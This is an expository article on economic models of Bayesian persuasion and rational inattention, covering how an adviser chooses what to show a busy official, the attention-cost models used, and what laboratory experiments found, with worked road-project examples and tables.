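# Attention management and the persuasion of rationally inattentive decision-makers

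## The busy reader and the adviser who chooses what to show

Attention management is choosing what information to show someone who will not take in all of it. Economists study it with small mathematical models in which an adviser chooses what to show and a reader chooses how much of it to absorb, then makes a decision.

A typical reader is an official who must approve or reject a road project by the end of the week. The surveys, cost estimates and letters of objection run to several thousand pages, but the official has perhaps an hour and spends it reading an adviser's brief, which omits nearly everything. The adviser may, like the official, want the road only if it is worth its cost, or may want it whatever the surveys show. Economists use the models to work out what each kind of adviser would omit and how much the official can still learn from the brief.

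### Scarce attention

The argument that attention is the scarce resource goes back to Herbert Simon, who made it at a series of symposia that Johns Hopkins University and the Brookings Institution held in Washington in 1969 and 1970 (Greenberger 1971, *Computers, communications, and the public interest*). Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, just as a growing population of rabbits uses up lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). It follows that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. Simon told friends to include their reading time when working out what the New York Times cost them.

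Organizations tend to forget that information takes attention to read. Simon gave the example of a Foreign Office whose teletypes fell behind during busy periods in world affairs (quoted in Caulfield, 2018, *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*). The office replaced them with much faster line printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the foreign minister and other readers could cope with the larger volume of dispatches.

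Simon's remedy was a filter. A new computer or department lightens the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it puts out. It can do this by storing material that other people would otherwise have to receive, or by turning the material into something that takes less time to read. In the extracts in *Information and Attention*, Simon's crucial question is how much information a system will allow an organization to withhold from its other parts. Designers usually start with the information the system will supply, which Simon thought was backwards.

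Two members of the panel had reservations. The political scientist Karl Deutsch thought Simon was too ready to discard information. By Caulfield's account, Deutsch wanted some redundancy in an organization's channels, so that a single bottleneck could not eliminate a relevant fact. The economist Martin Shubik agreed that the best information system need not process the most data, but his concern was deception. He said that full accounts do not protect the average stockholder, and that a swindler can use financial details and footnotes to fool people who do not understand them. Simon had treated the filter as an engineering problem, whereas the economic models start by specifying the aims of whoever chooses what to show.

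### States, beliefs and reports

The *state* is the unknown fact on which the right decision depends, here whether the project is good or bad. The official's *prior* is the probability he or she assigns to a good project before reading anything, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. A *report* here is a rule rather than a single document. The rule, which the official knows, sets the messages the adviser will send in each state, possibly with some randomness. *Full disclosure* is the report that always reveals the state.

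The statistician David Blackwell gave "more informative" its standard meaning in the early 1950s. Report A is more informative than report B if someone who saw only A's messages could reproduce B by adding noise to them. B is then a *garbling* of A. Blackwell proved that this condition holds exactly when every decision-maker, whatever the stakes, does at least as well with A as with B, provided that reading takes no effort.

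The order leaves many pairs of reports unranked because which report is better depends on who uses it. Suppose that 30 projects in 100 are good. In the first report, the adviser marks half of the bad projects as bad and leaves the rest unmarked. In the second, the adviser certifies half of the good projects and leaves the rest unmarked. An official who approves only projects with at least a 0.5 chance of being good gets no use from the first report, because an unmarked project has only a 0.46 chance (30 out of 65). The second report lets this official approve 15 good projects. But a more lenient official, who approves any project with a chance above 0.2, would prefer the first report, because it lets them reject 35 bad projects they would otherwise approve.

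One constraint binds every report. The posteriors, each weighted by how often it arises, must average to the prior. To see why, multiply the probability of a message by the probability that the project is good given that message. The product is the probability that both things happen, the message and a good project. Add these products over all the messages, and the total is simply the probability of a good project:

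Σ P(message) × P(good | message) = P(good).

With the first report above, the sum is 0.35 × 0 + 0.65 × 0.46, which is 0.3. If the official understands the report, the adviser therefore cannot make them more optimistic on average. If one message raises the official's hopes, another must lower them. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that this is the only restriction, so for any collection of posteriors that averages to the prior, there is a report that produces it.

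### What a biased adviser can achieve when reading is free

An adviser with an agenda can gain a good deal from that freedom. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example, a prosecutor who wants a conviction tries to persuade a judge who wants the truth. The same numbers fit the road project. The prior probability that the project is good is 0.3, and reading takes the official no effort. The official gets a payoff of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and so approves when the posterior is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 the official is indifferent and is assumed to approve.) The adviser gets 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, whether or not the project is good.

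If the adviser sends no information, the official rejects every project. If the adviser discloses everything, the official approves the good ones, so the probability of approval is 0.3.

The adviser can do better by mixing some bad projects in with the good ones. Imagine 100 such projects, of which 30 are good, and a report with two messages, "favorable" and "unfavorable". The official will approve the favorable pile as long as at least half of it is good. The adviser should put all 30 good projects in that pile, since each makes room for one bad project, and then add 30 bad ones, the most the official will accept. For a single project, this means sending "favorable" if it is good. If it is bad, the adviser sends "favorable" with probability 3/7 and "unfavorable" with probability 4/7. Since 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3, "favorable" arises with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and leads to a posterior of exactly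 0.5. "Unfavorable" arises with probability 0.4 and leads to a posterior of 0. The average posterior is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which equals the prior, as it must.

No report can raise the probability of approval above 0.6. Approval requires a posterior of at least 0.5, so if approval has probability p, the approved projects contribute at least 0.5p to the average posterior. That average is 0.3, so 0.5p can be at most 0.3.

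| Report | Approved, of 100 projects | Good projects among them | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Adviser's best report | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The last column shows that with the adviser's best report, the official makes 70 correct decisions in 100, the same number as an official who rejects everything unread. The adviser gets the whole benefit of the report, even though it contains real information and the official uses it perfectly.

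Two features of the adviser's report hold much more widely. An official who rejects is certain that the project is bad, because moving a good project from the reject pile to the approve pile would let the adviser get a bad one approved too. An official who approves is only just willing to do so, because otherwise the adviser could get more bad projects approved. Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a method that works for other payoffs. It starts by plotting the adviser's payoff against the official's posterior. In this example the plot is a step, with a payoff of 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there on. If a report splits the prior into two posteriors, the adviser's expected payoff is the height at the prior of the straight line joining those two points on the plot. The best line here runs from a payoff of 0 at posterior 0 to a payoff of 1 at posterior 0.5, and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.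 If the prior were 0.5 or more, no line would be higher than the step at that point, so the adviser would gain nothing by informing the official.

A committee can fare worse than a single official. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) describes three voters, three equally likely states and a proposal that in each state gives a different voter a payoff of 1.1 and the other two a payoff of −1 each. The voters would reject the proposal without any information about the state, and a majority would still reject it if they knew the state. But a politician can design a pilot test that rules out one of the states. The two voters who could still benefit then each have an even chance of doing so, expect a small gain, and vote yes. The proposal always passes, and every voter is worse off on average.

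### Why the adviser has to be bound by the report

The figure of 0.6 depends on *commitment*, the assumption that the adviser fixes the reporting rule in advance and cannot depart from it after seeing the state. Without commitment, an adviser who learned that a project was bad would send "favorable" even if the rule called for "unfavorable". The official would foresee this, learn nothing from "favorable", and reject every project, leaving the adviser worse off than with commitment.

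Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the commitment assumption is strong and list settings where it roughly holds. American prosecutors must hand over material evidence that favors the accused. Schools fix their grading scales before they see students' work, and medical researchers who want to publish in the major journals must register a trial before they enroll anyone. Kamenica (2019) describes an arrangement equivalent to commitment, in which the adviser chooses in public how much to find out, learns the result in private, and may then hold back facts but not invent them. Titova shows that an adviser with verifiable evidence can reach the same payoff without commitment, at least in the adviser's preferred equilibrium. Where none of this applies, the result still gives an upper bound, since Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no weaker form of communication gives the adviser a larger gain.

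The official's knowledge of the rule matters just as much. An official who mistook the adviser's report for full disclosure would approve everything in the favorable pile, however many bad projects the adviser put there, and the limit of 0.6 would no longer apply. In practice, officials often have only a vague idea of how the contents of a brief were chosen, so the benchmark overstates what they know.

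### A reader who decides how much to read

The benchmark leaves out Simon's problem because it assumes that the official absorbs every message effortlessly. The theory of rational inattention, which the macroeconomist Christopher Sims proposed in papers of 1998 and 2003, addresses that problem. Sims drew on the work of Claude Shannon, the engineer who in 1948 worked out how much information a telephone line or any other channel can carry. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) treats a person as a channel with finite capacity, which limits how closely their actions can respond to the world. Lecture slides by Stevens (2022) list the theory's premises: all uncertainty takes the form of objectively true probabilities, information is whatever reduces uncertainty in Shannon's sense, and the capacity that people devote to a decision limits how well they make it.

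Later work usually replaces the fixed capacity with a cost of information. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews the standard version, in which a person chooses what to learn, receives the resulting signal, and then acts. The person chooses what to learn so as to maximize the expected payoff from the decision minus the cost of the information. Researchers disagree about how to measure that cost. Unlike older models of costly information, the theory lets the person learn about anything, in any degree of detail, and so choose which kinds of mistake to risk. For example, an official may read the cost estimates closely and skim the traffic forecast, accepting a greater risk of error about traffic.

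The inattention is rational because the official ignores only what is not worth the effort of reading. Some predictions hold under almost any assumption about that effort. The official makes random errors, so two equally good projects may get different decisions. Decisions track the facts more closely when the stakes are higher or reading is easier. If reading takes enough effort, or the prior favors one decision strongly enough, the official acts on the prior without opening the brief. The biased adviser's best report from the previous example gave the official no benefit, so the official would not read it if doing so took even a little effort.

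Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, put such a reader into the persuasion problem. The adviser commits to a report, which is a rule for choosing what message to send. The official learns the rule and, before any message arrives, decides how closely to attend to each possible message. When the message arrives, the official perceives it imperfectly and acts on that perception. Partial attention garbles the report a second time, so the official never learns more than the adviser sent. Blackwell's theorem no longer determines which report is best, because it applies to readers who absorb reports in full, and the official may read a more informative report less well.

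### Decision quality and net payoff

When reading takes effort, a brief can be good for the reader in two senses. *Decision quality* is the payoff that the official expects from the decision itself. *Net payoff* is decision quality minus the effort of reading. In an invented example, a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. A long brief leads to the right decision 95 percent of the time and requires 0.2 in effort, for a net payoff of 0.75. A one-page brief leads to the right decision 85 percent of the time and requires 0.05 in effort, for a net payoff of 0.80. The official therefore prefers the one-page brief, even though the long one gives higher decision quality.

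The official chooses how much to read with net payoff in mind. The adviser in Bloedel and Segal's model does not count the reading cost at all, because the official bears it privately. The adviser's payoff is

α × (1 if the official approves, 0 if not) + β × (the official's decision quality),

where α is the weight on approval for its own sake and β the weight on getting the decision right. With α = 0 and β = 1 the two parties agree completely about which projects should go ahead. With α = 1 and β = 0 the adviser is the one from the benchmark, who always wants approval. Even in the case of complete agreement a conflict remains, since this adviser would like the official to read more carefully than the official cares to, and has no way to compel it. Simon had a more considerate adviser in mind. The proper aim of a management information system, in the essay that Conversable Economist excerpts,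 was to cut the time that a manager must spend receiving information. Which description fits depends on the job. A chief of staff who answers for the minister's decisions, and not for the minister's evenings, is close to Bloedel and Segal's adviser.

An adviser may therefore withhold information either to bias the decision or to redirect attention. In the benchmark, the adviser biases the decision by hiding which 30 of the 60 favorable projects are bad. An adviser who agrees with the official about the decision may still want to redirect attention. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel explains that when the right choice is clear-cut, the adviser sends a recommendation without the detail so that the official studies the less obvious cases more closely. If a brief omits the size of a project's benefits, the official cannot tell from the omission alone which reason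 the adviser had.

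## Choosing how to model the cost of attention

What an adviser should leave out of a brief depends on what the official gives up by reading it. Economists model this cost of attention in several ways, and in one of these models, an adviser who shares the official's goals never has a reason to omit anything.

### A fixed capacity or a price

Most versions measure attention by *mutual information*, which Shannon built on entropy, a number for how uncertain someone is. If an official gives a project probability p of being good, the entropy of that belief is

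−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 for an official who is certain, 0.61 at the road project's prior of 0.3, and 0.69 at p = 0.5, where it is highest. Mutual information is the average amount by which reading lowers entropy. An official who starts at the prior of 0.3 and learns for certain whether the project is good therefore takes in 0.61 units of information.

S is the state, X is the adviser's message and M is what the official perceives of the message. In Sims's original version, the official has a fixed capacity C and can take in any part of the message, as long as the mutual information I(X;M) is no more than C. Bloedel and Segal point out that if this is the only limit, and both parties want the same decisions, full disclosure is always optimal. If the adviser sends only a summary, the official takes in part of it. If the adviser had sent everything, the official could have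 reduced it to the same summary and taken in the same part. This would use no more capacity, because a perception that depends on the facts only through the summary cannot carry more information about the facts than about the summary. Full disclosure therefore gives the official every option the summary did, and others too. The official picks the option with the highest decision quality, which is also what the adviser wants.

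The argument fails when attention has a cost. In the earlier example, an official with enough capacity to read either brief reads the long one, because unused capacity has no value. An official for whom attention is costly reads the short one, which has the higher net payoff. An adviser who cares only about decision quality would then prefer to withdraw the short brief, because the official would still read the long one. Its net payoff is 0.75, compared with 0.70 for rejecting every project unread. An adviser cannot forbid skimming, but the design of a report determines what the official learns from skimming it.

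A busy official with only an hour can use any minutes saved on the road project for the next file. For a single brief, attention is therefore better modelled as having a cost than as a fixed capacity, even though the official's total time is fixed. The fixed-capacity result suits an adviser who fills the whole hour and cares about every decision the official makes in it.

In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) devised a test to tell the two versions apart. If capacity is fixed, people can learn in the same ways whatever the reward, so they should never gain by giving a low-reward task the same attention as a high-reward one. One experiment they reanalyzed comes from *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, in which Dean and Neligh (2023) asked people whether a screen of 100 balls had 49 or 51 red ones. People were right 67 percent of the time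 for a reward of 5 points and 71 percent of the time for 40 points. Giving the 5-point task the same attention as the 40-point task would have raised the average payoff from 3.34 to 3.55 points, a gain that fixed capacity rules out.

The fixed-capacity model failed in the same way when people had to count balls or pick out the most common shape on a screen. It also failed when people checked equations, though the result was not statistically significant, perhaps because they already got over 80 percent right for a small reward. Caplin and colleagues found no good evidence against a fixed capacity when people judged the size of an angle, where looking for longer may not help. Reading a file is presumably more like counting balls, so a price on attention is the better starting point for a brief.

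### Learning the facts or deciphering the message

Models of costly attention differ in what is costly for the official. In *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2022), it is learning about the state. The adviser makes some information available, the official chooses any garbling of it, and the cost depends on how far the official's beliefs about the project move. In Bloedel and Segal's model, the official instead incurs a cost for learning the adviser's message, in proportion to I(X;M).

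The difference shows up when a message contains noise. Because the official's perception depends on the state only through the message, Bloedel and Segal can split their cost in two:

I(X;M) = I(S;M) + I(X;M|S).

The first term on the right is what the official learns about the project. The second is what the official learns about the part of the message that the state does not determine, such as the result of the adviser's coin flip. An official who follows the message closely uses attention on both.

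The biased adviser's report from the road example, which called some of the bad projects favorable at random, illustrates the point. The table shows how much information, measured as mutual information, an official gets from reading each report in full.

| Report | Learned about the project | Learned about the adviser's randomizing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
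| Biased adviser's report | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

The biased report conveys about a third as much about the project as the other report, but takes more attention to read. If the attention required depended only on how much the official learned about the project, the biased report would require much less than the other.

Noise in a message takes attention only when it changes the verdict. An official can ignore a choice between two wordings that mean the same thing, and Bloedel and Segal prove that the adviser loses nothing by merging all messages that imply the same expected value for the project. Their version also lets the adviser determine, by choosing the report, what the official is uncertain about and how likely each possibility is before reading begins.

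### The Shannon cost and its choice rule

The most common cost function is λ times mutual information, where λ is the payoff the official gives up for each unit of information. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) lets λ vary with circumstances and gives clear organization as a reason for it to be low. On that view, a good layout helps the official by making the same facts easier to learn, which is separate from deciding what to omit.

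Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out in 2015 how a person with this cost behaves. If u(a,s) is the payoff from action a in state s, the probability of choosing a in that state is

P(a|s) = P(a) exp(u(a,s)/λ) / Σ P(b) exp(u(b,s)/λ),

where the sum runs over all the actions b, and P(a) is the probability of choosing a on average over all states. This is the logit rule that economists have long used to describe choices between, say, bus and car, except for the weights P(a). They tilt the official toward whatever looked best before reading.

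The rule follows from a condition that Dean and Neligh (2017) set out in an early draft of their paper. Under the Shannon cost, for any two actions a and b that the official sometimes chooses, the posterior probability of a state s after a divided by its posterior probability after b equals exp(u(a,s)/λ) divided by exp(u(b,s)/λ). By Bayes' rule, the posterior after action a is the prior times P(a|s)/P(a). Substituting this into the condition, and requiring the choice probabilities in each state to add up to one, gives the formula.

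Suppose that the adviser discloses everything about the road project, a correct decision is worth 1, and λ is 0.455, which makes exp(1/λ) equal to 9. The condition then puts the chance of a good project at 0.9 when the official approves and 0.1 when the official rejects. These must average to the prior of 0.3, so the official approves a quarter of all projects. According to the formula, the official approves a good project with probability

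(0.25 × 9) / (0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1) = 0.75,

and a bad one with probability 0.036. The errors are lopsided because the prior favors rejection. In all, 90 decisions in 100 are correct, compared with 70 if the official reads nothing. The reading costs 0.13, which leaves a net payoff of 0.77.

If the prior rises to 0.5, the official still reads until the probability is 0.9 or 0.1, but approves more often. If the prior falls to 0.05, outside that range, the official rejects the project unread. Doubling the value of a correct decision raises the odds of being correct from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, and so raises accuracy from 90 percent to nearly 99. Accuracy never reaches 100 percent because the marginal Shannon cost rises without limit as the official approaches certainty.

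### Quadratic costs and all-or-nothing effort

The Shannon cost belongs to a wider class that economists call *posterior-separable*. Each cost in this class is built from a convex function T of the official's beliefs, which is larger when the official is more certain. The cost is the average of T over the posteriors the official may reach, minus T at the prior. For the Shannon cost, T is entropy with its sign reversed. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) describes posterior-separable costs as the class on which most research has centered.

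One reason to take the class seriously is a result by Morris and Strack (2019), which *Attention and Social Learning* (2026) summarizes. It concerns a reader who watches evidence build up, incurs a cost for the time spent waiting, and stops at some point. With two equally likely states, the lowest expected cost of reaching any given set of posteriors has exactly this form. The formula can therefore describe someone who reads until convinced.

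Lipnowski and colleagues use a quadratic member of the class. Their cost is κ times the squared change in the probability of each state, summed over the states and averaged over the posteriors. They say they chose it mainly because it makes the adviser's problem solvable, but it also leads to different behavior than the Shannon cost. In the road project example, a κ of 0.625 gives the same posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1 as before. If a correct decision becomes worth 1.25 instead of 1, however, the official reads until certain. The quadratic cost does not rise steeply near certainty, so a reader with a large enough stake will keep reading until no doubt remains.

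All these readers can take in any part of a report, at any level of detail. In *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024), the official can only choose an effort level e. The official then takes in the whole message with probability e and otherwise learns nothing. The cost of this effort is λk(e), for some function k, and does not depend on what the message contains.

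For the official in the road example, reading a full disclosure is worth 0.3 because it raises the share of correct decisions from 70% to 100%. If the cost is λe, the official reads everything when λ is below 0.3 and nothing when it is above. If the cost is 0.25e², the best choice of e is 0.6. With either cost, the official gains nothing from reading the biased adviser's report, so e is 0.

This version is cruder but useful, because an official who cannot skim never responds to a more informative report by putting in less effort. An official with one of the flexible costs may well do so, which is why a well-meaning adviser might withhold information from that official. Dall'Ara's version also allows for someone to spend an evening on a newsletter that turns out to hold nothing of interest, whereas with the flexible costs a reader who knows that a report is uninformative spends no effort on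 it.

### What people do in the laboratory

Dean and Neligh's screens of colored balls are well suited to testing these costs. Subjects had no time limit, so anyone could count the balls and be right every time. Mistakes therefore reflect unwillingness to make the effort. Most of the following figures come from the draft, Dean and Neligh (2018), which reaches the same conclusions as the published paper.

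Their first experiment asked whether people adjust their attention or choose with a constant amount of noise. Its 28 participants could take a sure 50 points or a risky option that gave 52 or 55 points in one state and 30 or 40 in the other. Each point was worth a one percent chance of a cash prize. With so little at stake, few looked closely. The experimenters then added a third option, worth 100 points in the state where the risky option did badly and nothing in the other. That made counting worthwhile, and people who counted sometimes discovered that the original risky option was the best. In the state that favored it, participants chose it 56 percent of the time, up from 28 percent. If attention were constant, adding an option could not have raised that share. Similarly, a new proposal may lead an official to read a file that was not worth reading before.

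The second experiment varied the reward. Its 52 participants were right 67 percent of the time for 5 points and 75 percent of the time for 95 points. Accuracy rose with the reward, as rational inattention implies, and 81 percent of the participants behaved consistently with some cost of attention. But the increase was much smaller than the Shannon cost implies. Under that cost, multiplying the reward by 19 raises the odds of a correct answer to the nineteenth power, so odds of 2 to 1 at 5 points should become more than 500,000 to 1 at 95 points. The actual odds were 3 to 1. Averages exaggerate the misfit, because mixing people with different costs also makes the group's accuracy rise less with the reward. But the misfit also appeared within individuals. In 221 comparisons between two reward levels for the same person, accuracy rose significantly less than the Shannon cost implies in 66 and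 significantly more in 8.

A further experiment varied the prior. Posterior-separable costs imply that people either reach the same posteriors as before or stop looking, as the official did in the road example. The results were mixed. About 30 percent of the participants predicted to stop looking always chose the likelier answer, compared with 13 percent or fewer of those predicted to continue. Those predicted to continue mostly reached similar posteriors.

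The last experiment exposed another weakness in the Shannon cost. Under that cost, telling 50 red balls from 51 is no harder than telling 41 from 60, provided the stakes are the same. The 23 participants found the close cases harder. Each additional ball of distance from the threshold raised the share of correct answers by about 3 percentage points. In the 2017 draft, Dean and Neligh also reported a version in which 24 people looked for the most common letter in a grid, and the Shannon cost did reasonably well there. It may be adequate when the possibilities have no natural order. It is less suitable when an official must judge whether a cost estimate is just above or just below the budget, because the two are easy to confuse.

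Dean and Neligh corrected both faults. They used Hébert and Woodford's cost, which makes nearby states harder to tell apart by adding a separate cost for distinguishing between neighbors. They slowed the response to rewards by fitting a family of posterior-separable costs with a parameter, ρ, for how steeply the cost climbs near certainty. This parameter is 0 for the quadratic cost and 1 for the Shannon cost, but a value of about 13 fit the reward experiment best. This evidence suggests that the quadratic cost predicts too fast a response to rewards, even more so than the Shannon cost.

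Unlike these participants, the buyers in Almog and Martin's (2024) experiment faced someone trying to influence them. In a game played by 238 people in Hamburg, a seller knew whether a product was worth 100 or 50 to the buyer. High-value products always had a price of 50, while the seller of a low-value product could ask 25 or bluff by asking 50. The buyer saw the price, but had to add up 20 numbers within two minutes to learn the value. If the buyer refused, the seller got nothing in one treatment and 20 points in the other, which made bluffing less risky. Sellers bluffed more in the second treatment. Buyers expected this and made fewer mistakes when the price was 50, accepting fewer low-value products and rejecting fewer high-value ones.

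The drop in wrongly rejected products contradicts the Shannon cost. More bluffing lowers the prior that a high-priced product is good. Under the Shannon cost, a fall in the prior from 0.5 to 0.3 in the road example raises the share of good projects that the official rejects from 10 percent to 25 percent, because the posteriors do not change. Almog and Martin's buyers instead rejected a smaller share of good products, and they seem to have demanded stronger evidence before rejecting. The comparison is complicated because buyers refused so many offers that Almog and Martin had to allow for a dislike of unfair prices. Still, the experiment gives some reason to hope that readers become more careful when they know an adviser has a motive to mislead.

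Spurlino (2026), in *Rationally inattentive and strategically (Un)sophisticated*, found a limit to this care. Two players each decided whether to accept a deal that would benefit one of them at the other's expense, and each could make an effort to work out who would benefit. A well-informed opponent accepts mostly the deals that are bad for you, so you should concentrate on spotting those. Most participants ignored whether their opponent's task was easy or hard, but they did adjust when they played a computer whose stated strategy copied how people had behaved on average. In the models of persuasion, the official is assumed to understand the adviser's rule. Spurlino's result suggests telling the official in plain terms how the adviser selects material.

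People also misjudge their own attention. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, asked participants what they would pay to make a task easier. Participants offered more when accuracy earned more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had known their own attention costs. Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, examined millions of online chess moves, where time spent on one move leaves less for later ones. Strong players balanced the two well, while weak players spent too long on each move. Players strayed further from the optimum when they had less time, which is a problem for applying these models to officials who have little time.

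### Matching the cost to the material

Bloedel and Segal's cost is the natural choice for a written brief, because the official's task is to work out what the adviser is saying, and hedges or erratic verdicts make that harder. Dall'Ara compares this to a social-media user deciphering an influencer's advertisement.

The cost that Lipnowski and colleagues use suits a data archive. The adviser decides which records to make available, and the official, or more likely the official's staff, uses them to investigate the road project. The effort this takes depends on how much they want to find out about the road. Dall'Ara gives the example of a firm that processes data from an intermediary.

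All-or-nothing effort better describes a subscription or a standing weekly briefing. The official spends money or time before knowing what the issue will contain, and mainly has to decide whether to look at it at all.

Many real filters combine all-or-nothing effort with a flexible cost. An official first decides whether to open the brief and then how closely to read it, so a designer should check that a proposed omission makes sense under both models. Under either model, the evidence suggests that the Shannon and quadratic formulas overstate how much more carefully an official will read when the stakes rise, so an adviser should not use them to predict that a decision's importance will make the official read carefully. Neither formula accounts for close calls being harder to read than clear ones, so an adviser who relies on them should mark borderline figures explicitly, for instance by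 stating how far a cost estimate lies from the budget.

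## Filtering for a reader whose goals the adviser shares

In the earlier example, the adviser wanted the same decision as the official but gave no weight to reading time, and gained by withdrawing a one-page brief so that the official would read the long one. This worked because the official had only two documents to choose between. If the official can skim the long brief and learn only what the short one contained, the adviser needs to omit something whose effect the official cannot undo by skimming.

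### Two possible states

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, consider an official who can skim freely and whose effort goes into learning about the state. They prove that if there are only two states, full disclosure is the adviser's best report in every decision problem. With three or more states, omitting information improves the decision in some problems but not all.

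With two states, the official's belief is a single number, the probability that the project is good, and reading can only move it up or down. In the earlier example with the Shannon cost, an official who had the whole file read until that probability was 0.9 or 0.1. The adviser could withhold facts to stop the official short of 0.9, but no report would take the official past it. If a report contained enough information to reach 0.95, the official would prefer to ignore part of it and stop at 0.9, for the same reason as before. Withholding can therefore only leave the official less certain, which this adviser never wants.

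The official still gets 10 decisions in 100 wrong. According to *Attention Management*'s companion text in *Essays in Dynamic Games and Information Economics*, full information is optimal even though the reader will typically not pay full attention to it. Bloedel and Segal prove the same two-state result for a reader whose effort goes into deciphering the message.

### How a third state divides attention

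Suppose that the road now exists and the official must set its maintenance budget. The right change from last year's budget is a cut of $1 million (state −1), no change (0) or a rise of $1 million (1), and the official can choose any amount in between. The official now has to find out whether the budget should change and in which direction. An official with the whole file may look into the direction and neglect whether any change is needed.

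Lipnowski and colleagues analyzed this kind of problem in 2022. If the official chooses a and the state is θ, the payoff from the decision is −(a − θ)², so large errors count for much more than small ones. The best choice is the average of the states, weighted by the official's posterior. An official who thinks a rise is right with probability 2/3, and no change with probability 1/3, raises the budget by two-thirds of a million. The attention cost is the quadratic one from the previous section, κ times the squared distance between the posterior and the prior. Lipnowski and colleagues give the example of a teacher who cares only about a student's score and is preparing the student for an exam on which the answer to each question is "true", "false" or "uncertain".

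### Which reports the official will read in full

The adviser can limit the search to *incentive-compatible* reports, which the official finds worth reading completely. If the official would ignore part of a report, the adviser could send only what the official would take in, and the decision would be the same. Lipnowski and colleagues also show that the adviser never needs more messages than there are states.

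To find out whether a report passes, imagine an official who stops telling two of its messages apart. The messages arrive with probabilities p and q, and lead to actions a and b and to posteriors ν and ω, each a list of the probabilities of the three states. After merging the messages, the official takes an action somewhere between a and b. The expected squared error rises by

pq/(p + q) × (a − b)².

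But the official's beliefs now stay closer to the prior, which saves an attention cost of

pq/(p + q) × κ‖ν − ω‖².

Here ‖ν − ω‖ is the ordinary distance between the two lists, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The factor pq/(p + q) cancels, so the official keeps the messages apart only if

|a − b| ≥ √κ ‖ν − ω‖.

The left side is how much the official's action changes from one message to the other, and the right side measures how much effort it takes to tell the two messages apart. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that once the adviser orders the messages by the actions they lead to, checking each neighboring pair is enough. If every neighboring pair passes, the official gains nothing from skimming in any other way either.

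Full disclosure has three messages, each of which makes the official certain of one state. The distance between any two of the resulting posteriors is √2. Neighboring actions differ by 1, so full disclosure is worth the official's effort only if κ is at most 0.5. Telling a needed cut from a needed rise takes the same effort but changes the action by 2, so it is worthwhile for κ up to 2. When κ is between 0.5 and 2, the official cares enough to find out which direction a change should take, but not enough to find out whether a change is needed.

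### A worked example

The following numbers are a new calculation from the paper's formulas, with the three states equally likely and κ = 0.7.

Let z be the posterior probability that no change is needed. The official's net payoff is then 0.65a² − 1.05z², plus terms whose average no report can alter. The official therefore wants the action to vary but z to stay where it is. Given the whole file, the official leaves z at its prior of 1/3 and learns either that a cut would be wrong or that a rise would be wrong. The action is 2/3 or −2/3. The budget is off by a third of a million when a change was needed and by two-thirds when none was, for an expected squared error of

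2/3 × 1/9 + 1/3 × 4/9 = 0.222.

The adviser can do better by *downplaying*, which means always reporting 0 when the state is 0 and sometimes reporting 0 when it is −1 or 1. Message 0 then leaves the reader in some doubt, so the posterior it produces is closer to the other two and takes less effort to tell apart from them. If the reader's probability that no change is needed is z after message 0, the squared distance between that posterior and certainty of a rise is (1 + 3z²)/2. The test requires 1 ≥ 0.7 × (1 + 3z²)/2, so z can be at most 0.787.

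If the adviser reports a share π of needed cuts and rises as 0, Bayes' rule gives z = 1/(1 + 2π). To lower z to 0.787, the adviser has to set π at about 0.135. The official then reads the whole report and is wrong only in those misreported cases, by one million each time. The expected squared error is 2/3 × 0.135, or 0.090.

The table also includes a cruder brief with only two messages, one for "cut" and one covering both "no change" and "rise".

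| What the official reads, at κ = 0.7 | Expected squared error | Attention cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file, skimmed as the official prefers | 0.222 | 0.156 | −0.378 |
| Whole file, read completely | 0 | 0.467 | −0.467 |
| Downplaying report | 0.090 | 0.360 | −0.451 |
| Two-message brief | 0.167 | 0.233 | −0.400 |

Downplaying cuts the error by more than half but more than doubles the attention cost, and the official ends up with a lower net payoff. It works by making it less worthwhile for the official to learn only the direction of the needed change. Because the report now shows some needed cuts and rises as zeros, learning only the direction would leave an error of 0.334 instead of 0.222. The net payoff from doing so falls from −0.378 to −0.451, exactly what the official gets from reading everything.

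### From downplaying to exaggerating

When attention takes more effort, the adviser should *exaggerate* instead, which means reporting −1 and 1 truthfully but reporting 0 as one of the extremes. In the mildest form, which Lipnowski and colleagues call separating exaggeration, the adviser reports every 0 as the same extreme, as in the two-message brief. If attention takes even more effort, the adviser reports some zeros as −1 and the rest as 1.

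The best report passes through five ranges as κ rises. Downplaying begins at κ = 0.5 and all reading stops above κ = 2, whatever the prior. The two cutoffs in between are

2 / (1 + ¾(1 + r)²) and 2 / (1 + 3r²),

where r is the prior probability of state 0 divided by one minus the size of the action the official would take without reading. With equal priors that action is 0, so r is 1/3 and the cutoffs are 0.857 and 1.5.

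| κ, with equal priors | Adviser's best report | Expected squared error | Error if the official has the whole file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Full disclosure | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.857 | Downplaying, with up to 25% of extreme states reported as 0 | 0 to 0.167 | 0.222 |
| 0.857 to 1.5 | Exaggerating, with every 0 reported as the same extreme | 0.167 | 0.222 |
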